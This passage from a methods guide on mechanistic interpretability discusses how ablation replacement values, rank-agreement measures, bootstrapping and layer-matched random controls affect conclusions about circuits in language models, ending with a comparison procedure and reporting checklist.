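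Heimersheim and Janiak had specified edges and token positions, but they tested the circuit by resampling whole heads, without distinguishing positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the choice of replacement value mattered much more, and the circuit did far better with means than with resampled activations. They conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit less if they had tested it with resampled edges, and more if they had used averaged ones. Scores also varied widely between prompts when the metric was the probability of the correct name.

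The third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. When edges were ablated at the specified positions, its accuracy was 0% with resampling, far lower than with means, because activations from prompts about athletes in other sports pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

This doesn't refute the original study, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate where the model looks up the sport, not to find every component needed to produce the answer. Ablating the circuit itself is the more relevant test for that purpose, and this destroyed the model's performance with both kinds of replacement. The 0% does show that the circuit can't overcome a contrary signal from the rest of the model, which is much harder than working without help from it.

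### Why zeros can flatter a circuit

Oskin compared three replacement values on the same sets of components, once by removing the set and once by keeping only the set.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the circuit: prediction stays the same | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The three values differed by at most seven percentage points when the experiment removed the circuit, but by 30 when it kept only the circuit. The circuit is a tiny part of the model, so the second test replaces almost everything, and the replacement value has far more influence on the remaining components' inputs and on the final logits.

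Zero ablation gives the highest score because it removes contributions that push against the predicted token, which has little to do with the circuit. In this model, those contributions typically total 20 times the net contribution in the token's favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes them, so the token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

Suppose the circuit adds 5 to the token's logit and the rest of the model subtracts 3, for a total of 2. Ablating the rest of the model also disturbs the circuit's inputs, so the circuit now adds only 2.5. If the ablation replaces the rest of the model's outputs with zeros, the logit is 2.5, which is higher than the original 2 even though the circuit contributes half as much. If the replacement outputs still subtract 3, the logit is −0.5.

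Zero ablation can also remove support for competing tokens. In a related test, Oskin zeroed every component at the prediction position, and the model still gave its original answer 12% of the time using only the token embedding. A test that keeps only a circuit therefore needs both an empty circuit and a random circuit of the same size as baselines.

A circuit can pass a zero-ablation test without relying entirely on this effect. Oskin excluded the predictions that needed no components, then searched for small sets of components that could produce the answer at one position when all other components at that position were set to zero. The median set had eight of the 46,080 components, while sets of eight random components failed in all 115 attempts.

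As a check, a similar search replaced the components outside the set with an estimate of what each layer normally passes on, instead of zeros. The median set size was 18, compared with 16 for the same search with zeros, which suggests that small sufficient sets exist with either replacement. But the search chose components separately for each replacement, so a set found with zeros might not pass the other test.

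The sets also weren't unique, since starting the search from a different place produced a completely different set for about a fifth of the predictions. A component's absence from one sufficient set is therefore poor evidence that it is unimportant. These figures come from one small model and components much smaller than heads, so the 30-point gap may differ for circuits made of whole heads.

### Matching the test to the claim

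Miller and colleagues say that, for edges and token positions, the test should match how the circuit is specified. The same rule applies to other claims about components.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The intact model depends on this head | Ablate the head alone |
| This head can replace another one | Ablate it with the other head intact, then with the other head missing |
| These heads are enough for the task | Keep these heads and ablate all others |
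| The heads communicate through these edges | Keep these edges and ablate all others, including those between circuit heads |
| The heads or edges act at these positions | Keep them only at these positions and ablate them elsewhere |
| The circuit works on every prompt | Report the spread of scores and the worst cases |

Published circuits often make several of these claims together. The IOI and Docstring circuits both specify edges and positions, so the appropriate test keeps only those edges at those positions. On that test, the IOI circuit overshoots the full model, and restricting the Docstring circuit to its specified positions sharply lowers its score. The original results of 87% and 58% support the weaker claim that the heads in each circuit can do most of the task when information can also move between them in ways the circuit diagram doesn't show.

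The replacement value also has to match the claim, as the X-Proportion model showed for information about position. If the claim is that the circuit's heads are enough to output a name at all, setting the other heads' outputs to zero keeps those heads from helping with that decision, but it may also remove outputs that work against the answer. Such a test is therefore worth repeating with averages over ordinary text in place of zeros.

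## Comparing two sets of importance scores

Two ablation methods rarely give identical scores, so an experimenter who has tried both needs to know how much the scores differ and whether chance could explain the difference. In an invented example, the experimenter ablates five heads twice, once at only the final token position and once at all token positions. Each score is the average drop in logit difference.

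| Head | Final-position score | Rank | All-position score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| C | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| E | 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 |

Four of the heads score about the same in both sets. Head B moves from last to first, which would happen if it mattered only at earlier positions.

### Measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores of head $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages, it is

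$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

An $r$ of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. For the five heads, $r = 0.478 / \sqrt{2.308 \times 5.288} = 0.14$.

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks, so it measures whether the two methods put the heads in the same order. When no heads are tied, it simplifies to

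$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of head $i$ and $n$ is the number of heads. Head B's rank differs by 4 and every other head's by 1, so the squares add up to 20 and $\rho = 1 - 120/120 = 0$.

Kendall correlation also compares orders, but one pair of heads at a time. Take the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. The five heads form ten pairs. The methods agree on the six pairs without B and disagree on the four with B, so the correlation is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

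Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked heads that two lists have in common. It suits an experimenter who plans to study only a few heads. The top three heads are A, C and D by final-position score and B, A and C by all-position score, so the overlap is 2 of 3.

The Jaccard index divides the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one. Here it is 2/4 = 0.5. It works for lists of different lengths, which makes it convenient for comparing circuits. When the lists are equally long, an overlap of $o$ gives a Jaccard index of $o/(2 - o)$, so the index is lower than any partial overlap but carries the same information.

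None of these measures would change if every all-position score were twice as large. The experimenter can divide each component's score under one method by its score under the other to find out whether one method gives larger effects. The ratios of all-position to final-position scores are 1.05 for A, 30 for B, 1 for C, 1.2 for D and 0.67 for E. The median ratio is 1.05, but the ratio of the totals is 6.9/3.9 = 1.77, because B accounts for 2.9 of the 3.0-point difference between the totals.

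The two methods differ on only one head, although a Spearman correlation of 0 might suggest that they are unrelated. Without head B, the Spearman and Kendall correlations would both be 1 and the Pearson correlation would be above 0.99. Plotting one set of scores against the other makes this obvious.

### How near-zero heads distort the result

Most heads in a model have little effect on any one task. Suppose the five heads belong to GPT-2 small and its other 139 heads have scores that round to zero. The table compares the results when those 139 tiny scores are in a random order under each method with the results when they are in the same order under both.

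| Measure | Five heads only | All 144, rest in random order | All 144, rest in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Spearman | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Kendall | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-20 overlap | – | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The Pearson correlation rises because both methods give the 139 unimportant heads lower scores than the five important ones. Spearman and Kendall weight every head equally, so the order of the unimportant heads largely determines the result. In the random case, the Spearman correlation would be only 0.10 even if both methods ranked the five important heads identically. The rank correlations between replacement values on the IOI task may have the same weakness.

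Top-k overlap avoids the problem of noise only if k is small enough. With k at 20, noise determines 15 of the 20 places in each list. It is therefore worth reporting the overlap for several values of k, along with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 144 share 2.8 heads on average.

Ratios can become meaninglessly large when the denominator is close to zero. If head B's final-position score were 0.01 instead of 0.1, its ratio would be 300, although the difference between its two scores would hardly change.

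One solution is to compute the correlations only over heads whose effect clearly exceeds the noise under at least one method. Requiring heads to pass a threshold under both methods, such as 0.2, would exclude head B and hide the only real disagreement.

Pinier and colleagues checked whether attribution patching could replace real patching in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The two methods' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, and the methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads. This is good evidence that the estimate finds the most important heads. But in the other models, the researchers used the estimated ranking to remove up to 30% of all heads, and agreement on the top 20 shows little about the heads ranked in the hundreds.

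In the same study, removing brain-like heads usually did more damage than removing random ones, even though the brain score and the function-vector score were almost uncorrelated. Heads with near-zero scores may also help explain this, because a modest overlap among the few heads that matter could easily be hidden in a correlation over thousands.

### Telling a method difference from noise

Even the same method gives somewhat different scores on different prompts. To measure this variation, an experimenter can split the prompts into two halves at random, score the heads on each half, and compare the two rankings. A difference between two methods is interesting only if it is larger than the difference between the halves. For example, when Haklay and colleagues changed how they combined scores across positions, over four times as many of the top edges changed as when they changed only the prompts.

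Noise in either method lowers the correlation between them. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of each method with itself on fresh prompts, then two methods that measure exactly the same thing would have an expected correlation of about

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that final-position scores from two different sets of prompts correlate at 0.8, and all-position scores at 0.9. The ceiling on the correlation between the methods is the square root of the product, about 0.85. A correlation of 0.83 would then be no evidence that the methods differ, while 0.4 would be strong evidence. A fair comparison uses a different half of the prompts for each method. If both methods use the same prompts, the peculiarities of those prompts affect both sets of scores and can push the correlation above the ceiling. The formula holds for Pearson correlation and is only a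 rough guide for other correlation measures.

Bootstrapping estimates how much a result could vary with the choice of prompts. The experimenter draws 200 prompts at random, with replacement, from an original set of 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They average each head's effects over this sample, recompute the ranking and the agreement measures, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each measure gives its interval. This takes almost no extra compute if the effects on each prompt have been saved.

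The bootstrap also shows which ranks to trust. If head D outranks head E in 990 of the 1,000 samples, the order is well established, but if it does so in only 600, a report should treat the two heads as tied. Both ablation methods should use the same sample each time, because the difference between their scores usually varies less than either score alone.

When the prompts come from a small number of templates, bootstrapping over single prompts makes the intervals too narrow, because prompts from the same template tend to give similar results. Resampling whole templates accounts for this. The bootstrap also can't capture randomness from sources other than the prompts. With resample ablation, for example, the scores also depend on which substitute prompts were drawn, so the experimenter has to repeat the run with new draws to measure that variation.

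A difference larger than the noise can be attributed to one choice only if the runs match in every other way. In the five-head example, only the ablated positions should differ, with the same model, prompts, metric and replacement vectors in both runs. An experimenter who also wants to compare zeros with means can run all four combinations of positions and replacement vectors. This shows whether the two choices interact, for example if zeros increase a head's score only when the ablation includes the first token.

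### Random controls

Removing 30 heads from a model may hurt its performance whichever 30 they are. A random control measures this effect by ablating other components chosen at random, which should match the original set in number, type and layer. Number matters because ablating more components usually does more damage, and type matters because an MLP block usually contributes far more to the model's output than a single head. Layer matters because early components can affect everything after them, so ablating a set from the first few layers may do more damage simply because of its position.

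Pinier and colleagues compared removing selected attention heads with removing the same number of random heads, but they did not match the two groups by layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that attend most to the odd item out lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it below 50%. The selected heads may be unusually unimportant, or they may be in layers where ablation does less harm. Pinier and colleagues suggest using layer-matched controls to distinguish between these explanations.

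One random set isn't enough for a comparison, because it might include an important head. Wang compared the group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small, and smaller sets within it, with five random sets each, matched by layer and number of heads. The table shows how much of the model's advantage on a repeated sequence each ablation removed.

| Ablated heads | Number | Advantage removed | Median control | Worst control |
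|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Group without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Group without the induction heads and one previous-token head | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |

In the middle row, removing the other 25 heads did great damage even with the induction heads intact, so the induction heads probably depend on information from them rather than merely having them as backups. In the last row, removing the 24 heads did more than twice as much damage as the median control, which alone would make them look special, but removing one of the five random sets did far more.

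With five controls, a set no different from a random one has a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage. Nineteen controls would bring this chance down to 5%. Five are enough for the whole group, where the gap is very large, but not for an effect of 13.5%.

Matching a control to the ablated set by layer fails when the set contains more than half of a layer's heads. If 20 of a layer's 32 heads are in the set, only 12 remain for the control, which must reuse at least eight heads from the set. This happened in Wang's experiment on Pythia-2.8B, where the set contained 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched control reused 222 heads from the set and removed 90.5% of the copying advantage, almost as much as the set itself (97.1%). Without accounting for the overlap, this result would suggest that any heads in those layers matter as much as the ablated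 set.

Wang therefore added a control of 443 heads from outside the group, not matched by layer, and ablating them removed 2.9%. These were about three-quarters of all the heads outside the group, so the result is strong evidence that heads outside the group contribute little to copying, at least while the group is intact. But the two sets are concentrated in different layers, so the comparison can't fully separate the heads' importance from their location.

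Some models are too fragile for the comparison. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating 32 random heads from outside the group removed 63.5% of the copying advantage, so Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

### Two attribution methods and six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026, later revised) shows how much a ranking can depend on the scoring method. The researchers tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions.

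One study scored every head and MLP block with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants when it computes the gradient. The study defined a task's circuit as the set of components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 prompts.

On the same prompt, the two methods' scores had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had one of 0.56. If the circuits in each pair were equal in size, the first pair would share about 37% of their components and the second pair about 72%.

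This comparison doesn't show which method is better or why their scores differ. EAP-IG and RelP use different gradients and evaluate them at different points, with RelP using the corrupted prompt. Varying the gradient and the evaluation point separately would show which contributes more to the difference in scores.

The overlap of 0.56 between tasks is also partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a list of the top 10% has about 24 places, and MLP blocks filled nearly all of them under EAP-IG. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least about 0.85, regardless of the tasks. Ranking heads and MLP blocks separately would better test whether two tasks use the same heads.

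The researchers tested each circuit by setting its components to zero and measuring accuracy on 200 prompts per task that they hadn't used to find the circuits. They used two measures. Necessity is the accuracy lost beyond the loss from a random control, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses, on average, when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is. They repeated both measurements with mean ablation and ran the whole analysis on circuits made of single MLP neurons.

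| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Removing a component circuit found by EAP-IG greatly reduced performance on its own task, but reduced performance on other tasks about as much. A high score from this method is therefore weak evidence that a component's role is specific to the task. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they varied so much between prompts that the task circuit included only about 4% of the neurons on a typical prompt's list, compared with 89% for components.

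Addition was a partial exception. In comparisons between pairs of circuits, ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The mean-ablation check supports the conclusion about specificity. Across all pairs of circuits and tasks, the accuracy lost under zero ablation had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy lost under mean ablation, for component circuits with either attribution method. The check changed how the circuits were tested but not the scores used to select their components, so it doesn't show that zero and mean ablation would rank components alike. The two methods may also agree because some circuits contain most of a model's MLP blocks, and removing those probably disables the model under either method.

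The random controls used components from outside each circuit, matched by number and type but not by layer. Matching by type isn't possible for some circuits. For example, the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. The measured necessity of such a circuit may partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. This doesn't affect the specificity gap, which uses no random control, or the neuron circuits, which contain only a small part of the model.

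Small models can also make it hard to distinguish a circuit from a random control. In OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 components, removing the control near the end of training did as much damage on the colour task as removing the circuit. The difference reappeared with larger circuits, chosen from the top 30% of components. Accuracy fell from at least 93% to 28–30% without the circuit and to 38–63% without the control.

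### Why low overlap doesn't prove a different mechanism

Two circuits can share few components and still perform the same task, because models often have several routes to the same answer. A search that removes unneeded components may keep one route on one run and a different route on the next.

Makou and colleagues compared the circuits found for common and rare words in their copying task. Circuits for different word frequencies had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated searches with the same frequency. The different edges alone therefore don't show that the model copies rare words in its own way. The researchers then tested each circuit on all the frequencies. Edges found for only one frequency also helped with the others, and the edges that most frequencies shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models.

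An invented example shows the two patterns to look for. The numbers are accuracies when only the circuit is intact.

| Circuit found on | Same mechanism: common words | Same mechanism: rare words | Different mechanisms: common words | Different mechanisms: rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 91% | 90% | 91% | 35% |
| Rare words | 90% | 91% | 30% | 90% |

The two circuits could have the same Jaccard index in both cases. Only testing each circuit on the other's prompts distinguishes them.

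A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from memory. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule, and their method detected the difference in these models. On the copying task, it could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it might have missed smaller differences.

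The test also has to keep only the edges the search selected. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher, and connections outside the circuits hid the differences between them.

High overlap can be misleading too, since two circuits may contain the same heads but connect them differently or use them at different token positions.

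The equivalent test for two rankings is to ablate the heads on which they disagree, on prompts that were not used for scoring. New prompts are needed because a head can rank highly partly by luck, and its effect on the original prompts then overstates its importance. In the five-head example, the top-three lists differ only in B and D. The experimenter would ablate each alone, then both together in case one compensates for the loss of the other, and compare the damage with that from ablating matched random heads.

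The choice of ablation in this test can favour one of the rankings. Ablating B at all token positions will probably confirm the all-position ranking, and ablating it only at the final position will probably confirm the final-position ranking. Neither result shows that the other ranking is wrong, because the two ablations measure different effects of B.

### A procedure for comparing two methods

1. Write down the question that the ranking should answer, such as which heads the model needs in order to choose the right name. Use it to choose the metric, the matched prompts and the type of component.
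2. Decide which single choice will differ between the two methods, and keep everything else the same.
3. Split the prompts at random into two halves for scoring and a third set for the final test. If there are few templates, keep all prompts from a template in the same set.
4. Check the code with a self-replacement test and print the tokens at the ablated positions.
5. Score every component with both methods on both halves. Save the signed effect on each prompt, so that negative heads stay visible and a bootstrap needs no new runs.
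6. Plot the two sets of scores against each other. Then compute a correlation over the components that stand out from the noise under either method, the top-k overlap for several values of k, and the ratio of total effects.
7. Compare the agreement between methods with each method's agreement with itself, and bootstrap over prompts to get intervals.
8. Find the components that moved furthest and investigate why. If the methods differ in token positions, for example, score those components at each position separately.
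9. On the third set of prompts, ablate the components on which the methods disagree, alone and together. Do the same with at least 19 random sets matched by number, type and layer.
10. Report all the results, including comparisons that showed no difference.

### What a report should state

Another team can reproduce a ranking only if the report gives the following details:

- the exact model and checkpoint, the numerical precision and the software version
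- the prompts or the code that generates them, how many there are, and whether the experimenter dropped any, such as those the model got wrong
- which parts the experimenter ablated, and whether they overwrote whole outputs or single edges
- the replacement value, the reference set behind it, and whether averages are separate for each position, shared within a role or pooled
- the ablated token positions, including what happens at the first token, at padding and during generation
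- the direction of the patch and an example of a matched pair of prompts
- the metric, and whether the experimenter averaged before or after taking ratios
- how scores from separate positions became one score, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute values
- the scores of all components with their intervals, not only the top of the list
- the number of random controls, what they match, how many components they share with the ablated set, and the median and range of their effects
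- the random seeds for prompts, substitute activations and controls
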